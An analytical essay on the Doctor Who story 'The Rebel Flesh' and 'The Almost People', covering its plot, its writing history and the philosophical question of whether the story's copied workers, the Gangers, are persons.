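# Doctor Who's "The Rebel Flesh" and "The Almost People": are copied people persons?

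## The story and how it was written

"The Rebel Flesh" and "The Almost People" form a two-part story in the sixth series of the revived *Doctor Who*, the BBC's science fiction programme. Matthew Graham wrote it and Julian Simpson directed it. In the story, factory workers do dangerous work through living copies of themselves, until a storm leaves the copies awake and independent, with their originals' memories. The characters spend much of the story's ninety minutes disagreeing about whether the copies are people.

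The Doctor, the programme's hero, is an alien who looks human and takes on a new body when he would otherwise die. In 2011 Matt Smith played the eleventh version of him. The Doctor travels through time and space in the TARDIS, a ship that looks like a blue police telephone box. His companions in this story are a young married couple, Amy Pond and Rory Williams.

### How the Flesh is meant to work

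The TARDIS lands on an island in the twenty-second century, where a thirteenth-century monastery now houses a factory that pumps acid to the mainland. The army owns the factory and contractors run it. In the transcript in TARDIS Guide's *The Rebel Flesh*, their foreman, Miranda Cleaves, explains that the acid is so dangerous that the factory was losing a worker every week, so the crew now mine it through doppelgängers, or Gangers.

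A Ganger starts as the Flesh, a milky liquid in a vat. Cleaves describes it as programmable matter that is learning to replicate itself at the cellular level. The crew take a reading of a worker and use it to shape the Flesh into a copy, down to the hair, voice and clothes. When the Doctor arrives, Jennifer Lucas is the only one not already working through a Ganger, and she goes through the routine. She puts her hand on a scanner, gets into a harness, and checks off her heart, breathing and motor functions. In another room, a small tank fills with Flesh. A face appears in it, and a second Jennifer sits up.

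The original then lies in the harness, seemingly asleep, and talks and works through the Ganger. Cleaves compares this to operating a forklift truck.

Two mechanisms are supposed to keep the arrangement harmless. If acid or fire destroys a Ganger, its nerve endings cut off (Jennifer compares this to an airbag), and the worker wakes up and gets a new Ganger. When the link between worker and Ganger shuts down, the Ganger returns to raw Flesh, so no copy should outlast its operator's shift.

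The opening scene plays all this for laughs until the last shot. Jennifer accidentally knocks her colleague Buzzer into the acid, and as his legs dissolve he complains about the nuisance while the others worry over the price of his protective suit. A moment later Buzzer comes down the corridor, joking about compensation. Tardis Wiki's *The Rebel Flesh (TV story)* describes the abandoned face in the last shot as dissolving "with a look of agony", which would conflict with the crew's account of the nerve endings. One fan's reading of an actor's expression is weak evidence, but the second episode returns to the point when Jennifer's Ganger says that she remembers dying like this.

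There are other signs that the crew do not fully understand what they are using. When the Doctor touches the Flesh, he feels it scanning him. Buzzer says that on the Isle of Sheppey, a Ganger got an electric shock, wandered off and killed his operator in the harness. Buzzer says he has seen the photographs. So the storm repeats on a larger scale something that has already happened at least once, and the industry kept using the Flesh anyway.

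### What happens on the island

Five people work in the factory: Cleaves, Jennifer, Buzzer, Jimmy and Dicken. It runs on solar power collected through a weathervane on the roof. The Doctor warns them that a solar storm is coming, but Cleaves refuses to stop pumping. The storm hits while the Doctor is trying to disconnect the weathervane. Electricity surges into the Flesh, and everyone is unconscious for about an hour.

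When they come round, the Gangers are walking about without operators. They have searched the crew's belongings, and the Doctor thinks they wanted proof that their memories are real. He brings the two groups together and nearly makes peace. Jimmy and his Ganger both remember the birth of Jimmy's son Adam, and they agree to look for the missing crew members together. Then the original Cleaves walks in with an electric probe and kills Buzzer's Ganger. The Gangers run, and return in acid suits to attack. The humans barricade themselves in the chapel, where they find a Ganger of the Doctor. The Flesh copied him when he touched it, so this Ganger has never had a harness or an operator.

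In the second episode Jennifer's Ganger calls for a revolution. She kills the original Jennifer and makes another copy of herself, which she destroys in front of Rory so that he will think she is the human one. A palm scanner rejects her as non-human, so she gets Rory to shut off the factory's cooling, and the acid begins to boil. With his unwitting help she then locks the other humans in beside the vat. The revolt breaks down when Jimmy's son, Adam, calls his father by hologram on his birthday. Jimmy's Ganger cannot bear it and runs to free the original Jimmy, but arrives too late. The dying Jimmy asks him to take the call and be Adam's father.

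The surviving Gangers now side with the humans, and Jennifer's Ganger, transformed into a monster, hunts them all through the collapsing monastery. Cleaves's Ganger and the Doctor's Ganger stay behind to hold a door, and they use the Doctor's sonic screwdriver, his all-purpose tool, to dissolve Jennifer's Ganger and themselves. Before the two Doctors part, they tell Amy, who could tell them apart only by their shoes, that they had swapped shoes and that she has been trusting the copy and shunning the original. In the last scene, the Doctor reveals that the Amy aboard the TARDIS is also a linked Ganger, and that the original Amy is captive elsewhere and about to give birth. He then dissolves the Ganger.

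| Character | The original | The Ganger |
|---|---|---|
| Miranda Cleaves | Survives; the Doctor gives her a cure for a blood clot in the brain | Dissolves while holding the door |
| Jennifer Lucas | Dies at the hands of her Ganger | Becomes a monster and dissolves; her extra copy dies earlier, in acid |
| Jimmy | Dies of acid burns | Survives and goes home to Adam |
| Buzzer | Dies at the hands of Jennifer's Ganger | Dies when Cleaves electrocutes him |
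| Dicken | Dies shutting a door against the monster | Survives |
| The Doctor | Survives | Dissolves while holding the door |

Accounts of the second episode differ in small ways. In Doctor Who Guide's *The Rebel Flesh*, a scene-by-scene synopsis of both parts, the vat boils over and kills Jimmy, and the Doctor later drops Jimmy's Ganger at a beach. In Tardis Wiki's *The Almost People (TV story)*, acid spits from under the lid into Jimmy's chest, and the Ganger goes to Jimmy's home. In both, the same characters survive, the TARDIS permanently stabilises the Gangers of Jimmy and Dicken, and the Doctor delivers Dicken's Ganger and Cleaves to an army press conference to tell the public what the Flesh is.

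At most one of each pair, original or Ganger, survives to leave the island, so Adam does not end up with two fathers. This is very convenient for the plot. The hardest practical question about an independent Ganger is what happens when original and copy both want the same life back. It comes up in the first episode, but the deaths have removed it by the end of the second.

### From "avatars that rebel" to the Flesh

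Graham was best known as co-creator of the police drama *Life on Mars*. He had written one earlier *Doctor Who* episode, "Fear Her", which was meant for children and which many older fans disliked. He was going to write for the 2010 series too, but pulled out for lack of time. In *Matthew Graham interview*, published by the entertainment site Den of Geek three days before "The Rebel Flesh" aired, he recalls that Steven Moffat, the programme's head writer, then sent him an email in capital letters, thanking him for the abandonment and asking about the following year.

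Graham and Moffat spent a day at Moffat's kitchen table. Moffat wanted two episodes that would build towards a very large event in the seventh episode, and he thought the story should have something to do with "avatars that rebel". "That was it," Graham said in the science fiction magazine SFX's *Doctor Who "The Rebel Flesh" Writer Interview*, though he adds that Moffat also wanted the avatars to look as if they were made of eyeball matter, white with little red capillaries. James Cameron's *Avatar*, in which people lie in pods and operate alien bodies by thought, was still in cinemas. Graham was at first afraid of looking like a plagiarist, but Moffat replied that this was Graham's problem.

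The two interviews appeared a day apart and differ slightly on how much Moffat contributed. In the Den of Geek interview, Graham credits him with a good deal more of the premise, including workers who copy themselves for jobs too dangerous or unpleasant to do in person, and copies that somehow take on a life of their own. The difference matters mainly for the credits. In both accounts, the idea began with avatars, bodies operated by somebody else, and the rebellion came later. Clones and androids in science fiction are usually separate creatures from the start, but a Ganger is at first the working body of a particular person, who speaks through its mouth and says "I". Much of the trouble over its status comes from this.

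Graham invented the Flesh, a programmable living matter, because he needed some way for the avatars to exist. Moffat had pictured the story in a factory, but Graham objected that he had seen a lot of factories and corridors with pipes in *Doctor Who*. He proposed a monastery converted into a factory, thinking of *The Name of the Rose*, the story of murders in a medieval abbey. For a while the workers were going to be monks, until he and Moffat decided that the tone was wrong. They kept the monastery, and Graham told SFX that once he had put the Flesh in its chapel, the story acquired "spiritual overtones" and began to resemble *Frankenstein*. In the episode, the Doctor watches Jennifer's Ganger sit up in the tank and jokes that he can see why they keep it in a church.

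*Frankenstein* also influenced the storm. Tardis Wiki points to the electricity that brings an artificial person to life, which comes more from the film versions than from Mary Shelley's novel. The other major influence is *The Thing*, John Carpenter's 1982 film about an Antarctic research station where an alien imitates the crew one by one and nobody can tell who is still human. According to the SFX interview, Moffat asked after the first draft for more uncertainty about whom to trust and who is who. Graham described the result to Den of Geek as *The Thing* in the context of *The Name of the Rose*.

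These two models conflict. Frankenstein's creature is a made being with a real grievance, and readers are supposed to listen to him, whereas the alien in *The Thing* is an impostor, and the sensible course is to burn it. Cleaves behaves as though she were in Carpenter's film, while the Doctor treats the Gangers more as Shelley's readers treat the creature. Graham clearly sympathised with the Gangers. He called the story "a Frankenstein's monster tale" whose complications are moral and social, and Tardis Wiki reports that he wanted the Gangers to be frightening without wanting to take over the world for the sake of it, since they were humans who deserved rights. But he also had to supply a monster, and he gave that role to Jennifer's Ganger.

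Graham struggled to write the story. He describes the early drafts as "unintelligible", with so many copies that he and his colleagues went through the script with marker pens to work out which characters were Gangers. The factory originally had a much larger staff, which the production reduced partly to save money and partly to make the place feel more claustrophobic. The second episode went through several radical rethinks. For a time it opened in another location, which Graham dropped as expensive and irrelevant. The final version also leaves out Jennifer's perfect recall, which in the drafts explained how her Ganger could remember earlier deaths when the system should have suppressed those memories.

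Graham wrote the closing scene with Amy last. Moffat had warned him on that first day that he might need something at the end of the sixth episode, but did not yet know what. He told Graham what had to happen only after Graham said he had finished the script, and Graham then wrote the scene with his own dialogue. Moffat also wanted the Doctor to be investigating the Flesh deliberately rather than stumbling on the monastery by chance. Graham had written a whole story in defence of the Gangers before he learned that it would end with the Doctor dissolving one, which may partly explain any tension between the ending and the rest.

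Filming ran from November 2010 to January 2011, largely at Caerphilly Castle in Wales. Each actor played both the original and the Ganger, wearing prosthetics for the half-formed faces. When the two shared a shot, a double seen from behind stood in for one of them. Sarah Smart, who played Jennifer, sometimes did not know which Jennifer she was playing. BBC One showed "The Rebel Flesh" on 21 May 2011 to 7.35 million viewers and "The Almost People" a week later to 6.72 million, the lowest figure of that series. The episodes scored 85 and 86 on the BBC's Appreciation Index, a score out of 100 from a panel of viewers.

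## Whether a Ganger is a person, and whose life it has

The characters treat three questions as one: whether the Flesh is alive, whether an independent Ganger is a person, and whether it is the same person as its original. These questions can have different answers. Moss is alive but is not a person, and Jennifer's Ganger might be a person with as much right to live as Jennifer Lucas without being Jennifer Lucas.

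The dialogue moves quickly between the three. When Cleaves lists what the Flesh can copy, the Doctor adds "Mind, soul?", and a few lines later they dispute whether the Flesh grows. The synopsis at Doctor Who TV offers only a choice between "faulty machinery" and "living, breathing, sentient beings", leaving out moss.

When the Doctor tells Cleaves that only living things grow, she replies that moss grows and that the Flesh is "no more than that". This is a better reply than it sounds. She accepts that the Flesh is alive but denies that anything follows from it, and people do scrape moss off roofs without a second thought. The serious disagreement is about personhood and identity.

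### The workers' case

Cleaves compares a Ganger to a forklift truck, which implies that the mind is in the harness and that the body talking to the Doctor has no more wishes of its own than a truck has. The crew could reasonably believe this of a linked Ganger, but the view depends entirely on there being an operator. After the storm, Cleaves still insists that cars don't fly themselves and cranes don't lift themselves, but elsewhere in the building a Ganger with no operator is playing Jimmy's Dusty Springfield record.

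So the workers need another argument. Jimmy tells Jennifer's Ganger that she is a copy and is "just pretending" to be like Jennifer. A good enough copy would plead for its life and insist that it was real whether or not it felt anything, so the pleading is poor evidence that the Ganger has feelings. Buzzer makes a simpler objection, that he worked with Jennifer Lucas, "not you". This would hold even if the Ganger were a person, because loyalty to a colleague does not automatically pass to somebody who remembers being her. The crew also have good reason to keep asking where the other Jennifer is.

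Cleaves accuses the Gangers of theft, though she is a Ganger herself. When the Doctor says that the Gangers want to connect to their lives, she corrects him, "Their stolen lives." The Doctor met her in the courtyard after the storm, out of her harness and ashamed of having abandoned her team, and she has defended the human side ever since. He discovers that she is a Ganger in the dining hall, when he hands her a plate from the microwave. She drops it only when he mentions that it is hot, and then asks why she didn't feel it.

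The TARDIS Guide transcript leaves it unclear whether she knew she was a Ganger. The Doctor tells her that she doesn't have to hide, but she seems bewildered. If she did not know, the crew's certainty that they are the originals is weaker evidence than they think, because she was just as certain on the same grounds. The m0vie blog (2011) describes half expecting a twist in which everyone on the base turned out to be a Ganger, much as the lunar worker in the film *Moon* discovers that he is a clone. None of the crew could have ruled this out from their memories.

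### The Doctor's replies

The Doctor answers the charge of theft by saying that the lives were "bequeathed", since the workers poured their own personalities into the Flesh. He is right that the Gangers stole nothing, because no independent Gangers existed when the memories went in, and the originals still have their memories. But "bequeathed" is also wrong. Nobody on the crew meant to give anything away, and a bequest takes effect when the giver dies, whereas the original Cleaves is alive and wants her life for herself. The originals could still lose the home and family they remember, even though the Gangers acquired the memories innocently.

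The card tower is the Doctor's best piece of evidence. He finds it on the dining hall table, and Buzzer recognises his own hobby, which his granddad taught him. The Doctor replies that the Ganger's granddad taught him too, and that both have the same childhood memories, "just as clear, just as real". This is historically false, because the grandfather taught only one boy and the Ganger's body is a few hours old. But the tower does show that a Ganger can use a skill from Buzzer's childhood without Buzzer operating it, and for a purpose unrelated to the factory's work.

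The Gangers' behaviour when no humans are watching also counts against the idea that they are pretending. The humans were unconscious when the Gangers searched the lockers and built the tower, so there was nobody to fool. In the second episode, as Doctor Who Guide recounts, Jimmy's Ganger stops at the chime of midnight to wish Adam a happy fifth birthday, with only other Gangers present. A sufficiently elaborate mechanism might do all this without feeling anything, but one could say the same of the human Buzzer, and the workers have no test that he would pass and his Ganger would fail, except checking what each is made of.

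When Jimmy wants the crew to protect themselves, the Doctor asks whether he is a violent man. Jimmy says no, and the Doctor asks why the other Jimmy would be. This is a reasonable prediction. If the Ganger has Jimmy's character, Jimmy is the best guide to his behaviour, and the Ganger does eventually run to save him. But Jimmy has never woken up as a piece of disposable equipment, so he can't really know what he would do. Likeness to a human being isn't always reassuring, either. Buzzer grabs a knife as soon as he sees Cleaves's half-formed face, and The Unaffiliated Critic's *Doctor Who 6×05* warns that the Gangers' human souls "may not turn out to be a recommendation in their favor". The exchange bears on whether to fear the Gangers, but it has little to do with whether they are people, since violent men are people too.

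When Dicken scoffs at the idea that Gangers have souls, the Doctor makes his last argument, a joke that "we were all jelly once", little eggs sitting in goop. This answers Buzzer's earlier remark that the Flesh is "just gunge", because something that starts as jelly can become a person. But it doesn't show that any particular jelly has become a person, since frogspawn is also jelly and doesn't become one.

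The Doctor is vague about whether the Gangers are people yet. He says that they are "becoming people" and, almost immediately afterwards, that they are "sacred life". In Doctor Who Guide's synopsis, the TARDIS finally stabilises the Gangers of Jimmy and Dicken, "making them into people". Taken literally, this would mean that a Ganger whose face still slips is not yet a person, which is hard to reconcile with the Doctor's fury when Cleaves kills Buzzer's Ganger. He appeals then to the Ganger's "real human heart", but a heart is only an organ, and pigs have hearts too, so this doesn't show that the Ganger was a person. It makes more sense to suppose that the TARDIS repairs the Gangers' bodies, and that they have been people since they woke up frightened and went looking for their belongings.

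### Jennifer in the locker room

Jennifer's Ganger gives the longest statement of a Ganger's own case when Rory finds her in the locker room. She tells him that as a little girl she wandered away from a picnic and got lost on the moors, and how sore her toes were in her red welly boots. She imagined another girl in red wellies, a stronger one who was "Jennifer too" and would lead her home. Then she gives her name, denies that she is "a factory part", and says that she had toast and wrote to her mum that day. When Rory asks where the real Jennifer is, she answers that she is Jennifer Lucas and remembers everything that happened in "her entire life".

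The speech combines two claims, that the Ganger has an inner life and that she is the original Jennifer. The toast and the letter are evidence that she cares about her mother and is afraid of being scrapped, but much weaker evidence that she is the woman who ate the toast. She switches from "I" to "her" at the crucial point. The childhood story also fits two Jennifers better than one, since the imagined girl was another Jennifer and not a replacement.

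Liza Futerman, in *Cloning and the Visual Formation of Identity in Doctor Who*, pays attention to what the Ganger is holding. The Ganger begins her story with her back to Rory. When the camera moves round, her face is white and unfinished, and a later shot shows a photograph in her hand of Jennifer as a child on a moor, in red boots. She looks into a mirror of the same size, panics, and covers it with a photograph of the adult Jennifer. She announces her name only after this, and her face becomes human soon afterwards.

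Futerman draws on the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who held that people organise their experience mainly as narrative. On this reading, the Ganger does openly what everyone does, assembling a self from stories and images and then taking it for something whole. Her claim to the name "parodies" the idea of a coherent individual identity because she both adopts the idea and undermines it. Antenna's *Matthew Graham's Doctor Who* (2011) called the photograph a cliché and considered the Dusty Springfield record a better container for a self.

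Futerman also doubts the memory itself, asking who took the picture if Jennifer was lost and alone. Somebody on the family picnic could have taken it before she wandered off. More importantly, Futerman's argument applies to the original Jennifer too, since she presumably also knows her childhood partly from photographs. If all identity is assembled this way, the Ganger's is no worse than hers. Yet Futerman calls the Ganger an "empty signifier" and thinks that Rory falls into a trap when he accepts her as the real Jennifer. Futerman can only make that criticism if there is an authentic Jennifer for the Ganger to fall short of, and the rest of the reading rules that out.

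Rory doesn't quite accept Jennifer's Ganger as the real Jennifer either. He behaves throughout as though there were two women who needed help. He calls the Ganger by her name, for which she thanks him, and lets nobody touch her, but he also risks his life looking for the other Jennifer. When he finds two Jennifers, each claiming to be the real one, he says that both must be saved.

The Unaffiliated Critic suggests that Rory sympathises with Jennifer's Ganger because he was once a copy himself. In the previous series, an alien intelligence made a plastic duplicate of Rory with his memories, and he lived as that duplicate for 2,000 years. He had to decide that he was Rory in every way that counted, or go mad. Nobody on the island mentions this, and FictionMachine offers a simpler explanation, that Rory is a nurse and helps people who panic. Both may be true, but only his history would explain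 why he so easily believes her claim to the name Jennifer.

### The two Doctors and the shoes

The Doctor's Ganger struggles at first, blurting out phrases from earlier Doctors until the Doctor steadies him and checks his memory with questions about old enemies. The two then finish each other's sentences and insist that they are equals. Amy disagrees, saying that one is the Doctor and the other only "almost" the Doctor. She tells them apart by their footwear, because acid destroyed the Doctor's shoes and he is wearing borrowed boots.

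In Mentalis' synopsis of both parts, *The Rebel Flesh / The Almost People*, the two Doctors swap places in the evacuation tower, where each disappears behind a console to repair the equipment. From then on, Amy and the crew mistake each for the other. The original Doctor is the one whom the humans order to sit apart on a barrel, who feels the pain of the discarded Flesh and shoves Amy against a wall, and whom Buzzer later knocks out. When the two tell Amy about the swap, she hugs the Ganger and calls him "twice the man I thought you were", a line that Doux Reviews (2011) singled out.

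An Hour of Who Day's *May 26* argues that if even Amy can't tell the difference, no one can judge the Gangers to be less than people. As it stands, this inference is too quick, because a forged painting is still a forgery even if an expert can't tell it from the original. The workers already grant that Gangers are excellent copies, and one more excellent copy would not change Jimmy's mind about whether they are pretending. The sonic screwdriver and the factory's palm scanner can tell Gangers from humans, so if Gangers owed their standing to being indistinguishable, they would lose it whenever either device identified them.

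The swap does refute Amy's belief that she could sense something missing in the Ganger. There was nothing to sense, and she was reacting only to which boots each Doctor wore. All her reasons for thinking the Doctor a person (his jokes, his memories and his concern for her) apply equally to the Ganger, so she can't consistently accept them in one case and ignore them in the other. This argument is about fairness and doesn't require the two to look alike, so it would work just as well for a Ganger with a half-formed face.

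The Doctor and his Ganger are an easy case because they like each other and neither has a home or a child that the other wants. The A.V. Club's *Doctor Who* review describes the Ganger as the Doctor "right down to, but not including, his shoes", and adds that viewers are asked to accept this because the Doctor does.

### Jimmy, Jimmy and Adam

Jimmy asks the Doctor whether he will get home for Adam's birthday. "What about me?" says his Ganger. "He's my son too." Jimmy asks sarcastically whether the Ganger was there at the birth. The Ganger says yes. He drank about eight pints of tea, and when they told him he had a wee boy, he burst out laughing without knowing why. Jimmy stops arguing. The Doctor calls the situation "a right old mess" and turns to getting everybody off the island.

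Some of these claims are much easier to settle than others. Miranda Cleaves and her Ganger get the same headaches at the same moments, and the Doctor traces the headaches to a blood clot that no surgeon on Earth can remove. If the Ganger has the clot too, she will die without medicine, just as the original will. Her claim to the medicine depends only on her being a person, and with enough of it the Doctor could treat them both. A claim to be Adam's father, or to live in Miranda Cleaves's house, is harder because it depends on being a particular person.

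People usually prove that a life is theirs by what they remember, but memory can't prove it here because a Ganger shares the original's memories. The original Cleaves sets a password so that no Ganger can send messages to the mainland, and her Ganger admires the precaution but guesses the password.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, described a closely related case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a man's body is failing and surgeons move his brain into a healthy body. He wakes up with his memories and character, and most people would say he has survived. He would also survive if the surgeons transplanted only half of his brain, since people can survive losing the other half. Now suppose each half could support his whole mental life, and the surgeons put the halves into two bodies. Two men wake up, and each seems to remember the same past.

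It would be arbitrary to say that the original man is one of the two, because each has an equally good claim. If he were both, they would have to be the same man as each other, although they can now live in different towns and never meet. If he is neither, he no longer exists. But either operation alone would have saved him, and Parfit thought it absurd to count a double success as a death. *The Tale Parfit Tells* (Read, 2015) quotes his conclusion that "personal identity is not what matters". What matters, in his view, is the psychological connection that carries a person's memories, intentions and character forward. A man can be connected in this way with two later men, even though he can be identical with only one.

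Before the storm there is one Jimmy, who works through a Ganger, and afterwards there are two men with his memories. The parallel is imperfect because one of them still has the old body, and some philosophers would say that this makes him Jimmy. The Dish's *The Philosophy Of Doctor Who* (2011) quotes Massimo Pigliucci's suggestion that personal identity requires an unbroken path through space and time. Such a path leads from the boy Jimmy to the man in the harness, while the Ganger's path starts in a tank. This requirement would also let the Doctor remain the same person through eleven bodies, since each turns into the next on the spot.

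Even if the original is Jimmy and the Ganger is not, on Parfit's view the Ganger still has everything that gave Jimmy reason to want to survive. He loves Adam and misses home "as much as you", as he puts it. Both men can be persons, and both can have the connection to Jimmy's past that matters, so that connection can't decide which of them goes home. Parfit's argument is about what a man has reason to care about in his own future, not how to divide a house, a marriage or a son. That decision requires other considerations. The original Jimmy can say that he has done nothing to forfeit his family, but so can his Ganger. Adam needs a father who remembers him, and either man would do, though they might also have shared the role.

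Critics compared this with an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which a transporter accident leaves two copies of the officer William Riker. The Unaffiliated Critic notes that the second Riker was exactly like the first except that he had lost his whole life. Reactor's *I Wish I Had an Evil Twin* (2011) observes that viewers want the familiar Riker to win, and that the other even gives up his first name. Viewers prefer whichever man they met first. The same article mentions the series *Farscape*, where a doubling produces two John Crichtons who love the same woman. Neither has a claim to be the original, but that makes their dispute no easier.

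Read, a follower of Wittgenstein, thinks Parfit makes duplication seem less troubling than it is. In Parfit's example, a man on Earth is about to die, but a machine has created a replica of him on Mars. Parfit argues that this is about as good as surviving. Read replies that it only seems so because the two are millions of miles apart. If they were in the same room, he argues, they would become different people as soon as one spoke and the other listened, and neither could face death for the other.

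This describes Jimmy's last scene well. The acid has burned him, his Ganger bends over him, and he jokes that he is "quite handsome from this angle". He then asks the Ganger to take his place. He is asking another man, and the request would make little sense if he thought he was about to go home in a different body. Parfit's point also holds, because Jimmy plainly finds some comfort in leaving his son Adam with somebody who remembers the day the boy was born. Mark Watches is unsure which pronoun to use and calls Adam "his (their???) son". The Doctor's word "bequeathed" is finally accurate here, because the life's owner is dying and gives it away on purpose.

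The Unaffiliated Critic's *Doctor Who 6×06* still says the episode "copped out a bit" with these deaths, and asks which Jimmy would have had the right to the life they both remember if neither had died. The human Jimmy's permission doesn't settle this, because he gives it only when he can no longer go home himself.

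## Why the humans and the Gangers turn on each other

Jimmy and his Ganger agree to look for their missing colleagues together, and minutes later their two crews are at war. By then each side has frightened the other several times, often without meaning to.

### From a rumour to an empty locker

Buzzer brings up the Isle of Sheppey as soon as he sees the dining hall, before he has knowingly met an independent Ganger. When he tells the story of the Ganger that killed its operator, Jimmy doubts that it happened. Jimmy also says a Ganger couldn't stay stable without an operator, and Cleaves had told everyone much the same a few minutes earlier.

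If the story is true, the crew have some reason to be afraid, because it involves the same technology, another electric shock and a victim who lay helpless in his harness. But Buzzer doesn't know why that Ganger killed, and the crew have better evidence in how their own Gangers behaved. The crew have just been unconscious for about an hour while those Gangers walked around the building. Nobody, including the Doctor, points out that the Gangers could have killed them but instead looked through the lockers and built a card tower.

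In the transcript at TARDIS Guide, Cleaves says that the Gangers have "ransacked" everything, and the Doctor corrects this to "searched". Anyone would be angry to find strangers going through their things, but the Gangers had no reason to think of themselves as strangers, since each of them remembered owning what was in the lockers. Someone looking for his own photographs could leave much the same mess as a burglar. Jimmy sensibly asks what they were searching for.

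The Gangers' unstable faces do more to divide the two groups. After the storm a Ganger can't reliably hold its human features, which the Doctor puts down to the early state of the technology. In the washroom Jennifer's Ganger sees her face slip in the mirror, vomits a lump of Flesh into the sink and hides in a cubicle. When Rory asks if she is all right, she stretches her arm and punches him through the door. She then extends her head toward him on a long neck and begs him to let the Gangers live, but he runs away. Amy later reminds the Doctor that he had said the Gangers wouldn't be violent, and he answers that he did say they were scared and angry.

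The crew also learn that two Gangers have been passing as Cleaves and Jennifer. When the Ganger Cleaves's face changes, Buzzer demands to know what she has done with the real Cleaves. The question is fair, although she has done nothing and both missing women are alive. But he also calls her "you thing" and grabs a knife, so she learns within seconds how her colleagues now regard her. As the m0vie blog observes, people who look like melted plastic are easy to single out and exclude, whatever the Doctor says about who is real.

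When Buzzer and Dicken go to fetch the acid suits, the locker is empty because the Gangers have taken them. Cleaves's Ganger is telling the others that they can now "strike at will". No human has yet killed an independent Ganger, so it isn't quite true that the Gangers wanted peace until the humans betrayed them. Taking the suits also puts the humans in danger, since acid is leaking all over the monastery. Cleaves's Ganger has just fled from a man with a knife and may be thinking of defence, but Buzzer and Dicken can't tell that from the empty locker.

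### Cleaves and the circuit probe

The Doctor finds the Gangers in the acid room and tells them that they and the humans can either tear each other apart or work together. They go with him, although Buzzer's Ganger apparently warned that it was a trick. The Doctor asks them to keep their human faces if they can, so that the humans will be less scared. He promises to recover the TARDIS and take both humans and Gangers off the island, which gives both sides a reason to wait.

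The original Cleaves has not agreed to the truce. She grumbles that the Doctor will have them all singing campfire songs, then walks in with a circuit probe that delivers about forty thousand volts. She says it would kill any human, so it should work on Gangers too. When the Doctor objects to the way she talks about them, she offers to discuss philosophy over a pint once "the real people" are safe. Amy asks what she is going to do to the Gangers, and Cleaves answers that they are monsters and mistakes.

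Cleaves is partly right. A foreman in an emergency has to protect her crew before she has settled whether the Gangers are persons, and Cleaves knows that a Ganger has been impersonating her and that Jennifer is missing. But killing the Gangers assumes that they aren't persons, so she isn't postponing the question. She would lose very little by waiting, because the Gangers in front of her are talking and one has just offered to help look for Jennifer.

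Cleaves electrocutes Buzzer's Ganger when he rushes at her. She has just announced that the Gangers must be destroyed, so it is hard to call this self-defence. When the Doctor says the Ganger is dead, she replies, "We call it decommissioned." FictionMachine (2025) lists human prejudice as one of the episode's themes. Prejudice describes Cleaves's behaviour here quite well, since the Doctor has just pointed out that she calls a Ganger "it" and a cattle prod "she". The charge is less fair to the rest of the crew, who have seen a hole punched through a wall and two colleagues vanish.

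Cleaves's Ganger is exasperated but not surprised, and remarks that this is "so typically me". In *What Lies Beneath*, a review of both episodes, James Bow calls the situation a philosophical Mexican standoff. Each side knows what the other is like, and neither is optimistic. The Doctor had tried to reassure Jimmy that his Ganger would be no more violent than he is. The same reasoning is alarming when applied to Cleaves, because her Ganger can tell how far she will go.

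After the killing, the Gangers have good reason to be afraid. Jennifer's Ganger says at once that the same will happen to all of them if they trust the humans. Rory, a human, then throws himself at Cleaves and disconnects the probe, but this doesn't change the mind of Jennifer's Ganger.

Cleaves says, "It's us and them now," and Dicken and Jimmy repeat it, Jimmy with a sigh. In the next scene Jennifer's Ganger says the same thing to the other Gangers, and Jimmy's and Dicken's Gangers repeat it. She adds that she will take care of "the spare one", meaning the original Jennifer. The crew used to think of Gangers as the spares.

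Matt Hills, the media scholar who wrote Antenna's essay on the first episode, reads these two scenes as mirror images and sees the story's real double as the process by which each group comes to fear the other. He is right about the language, but the two sides are not in the same position. Only one has killed, and only the humans can call the mainland and expect help. When Cleaves calls in the second episode, according to Tardis Wiki, she asks for the humans to be evacuated and orders the Gangers' incineration while three Gangers listen in. Her own Ganger, who had said she only wanted a quiet life, later diverts the rescue shuttle and leaves the humans to die when the factory explodes. Each side now has good evidence that the other is prepared to kill it.

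### The revolution

Jennifer's Ganger has a complaint that extends beyond the island. According to Doctor Who Guide, she has overcome the protocols that should suppress a Ganger's memories, and she remembers her previous deaths. She says the eyes are the last thing to melt. A BBC plot summary, reproduced by WhovianNet in *Plot details for Episode 6, The Almost People* (2011), says she remembers "every excruciating second" of every execution. If her memories are accurate, somebody felt the death played as a joke in the opening scene.

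Jennifer's Ganger isn't the only witness to the Gangers' suffering. A dying Ganger asks "Why?", and both Doctors hear the question in their heads. The one who hears it more strongly, and shoves Amy against a wall, turns out to be the original Doctor, who isn't made of Flesh and has no part in the Ganger's revolution. Jennifer's Ganger and Rory then find a heap of discarded Gangers that the factory has left to rot while they are still aware. (The production team had planned a pile of bodies but decided that was too grim, so they used life-sized dolls and added melted Flesh by computer.) Rory is so horrified that he wants the whole world to see it.

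Her case for revolt is therefore serious. The deaths are routine, presumably wherever industry uses the Flesh. The army owns the factory and Cleaves calls the Flesh "the government's worst kept secret", so an appeal to the authorities looks hopeless. The Gangers trusted the humans once, and one Ganger died within minutes. Cleaves's Ganger can't have the quiet life she wants either, because the original Cleaves is asking the mainland to burn her.

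None of this required Jennifer's Ganger to kill the original Jennifer Lucas, who had threatened nobody. In the opening scene the original apologises to Buzzer while his Ganger dissolves, and after the storm she hobbles around the monastery alone. The Ganger had told Rory about a strong Jennifer who would lead a lost one home, yet when the original is lost, the Ganger hunts her down.

The fight that Jennifer's Ganger stages with her own copy is even harder to defend. One of the two shows Rory a wound on her leg and says the Flesh can't reproduce it, and the fight ends with the copy in the acid. It is unclear whether the copy had a mind of its own. If it did, Jennifer's Ganger killed another Ganger to persuade Rory, unless the copy had agreed to die. If she was operating it from her own body, she used it up just as the factory used up its Gangers, even though she is the only character who claims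 to know what that feels like.

She also has an alternative, because Rory is willing to be a human witness for her. When he helps her lock the door of the acid room, he thinks they are making the others listen, so that the world will learn what the factory does with living Flesh. She is using him to trap his wife and friends beside a vat of boiling acid. Her pity for the discarded Gangers seems real, since Buzzer finds her comforting them, but she kills him too.

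In the drafts, Jennifer had perfect recall, so her Ganger remembered every terrible thing that had happened to the Flesh. Her motive was something like an injury, because the quietest member of the crew was alone with memories the others could forget. The finished episode reveals only that she got past the protocols. It doesn't explain why she managed it and Jimmy's Ganger didn't, so her rage can look like a flaw of temperament. But the cut also helps her argument, because any Ganger who got past the protocols might remember the same things, whereas perfect recall would have made her an exception.

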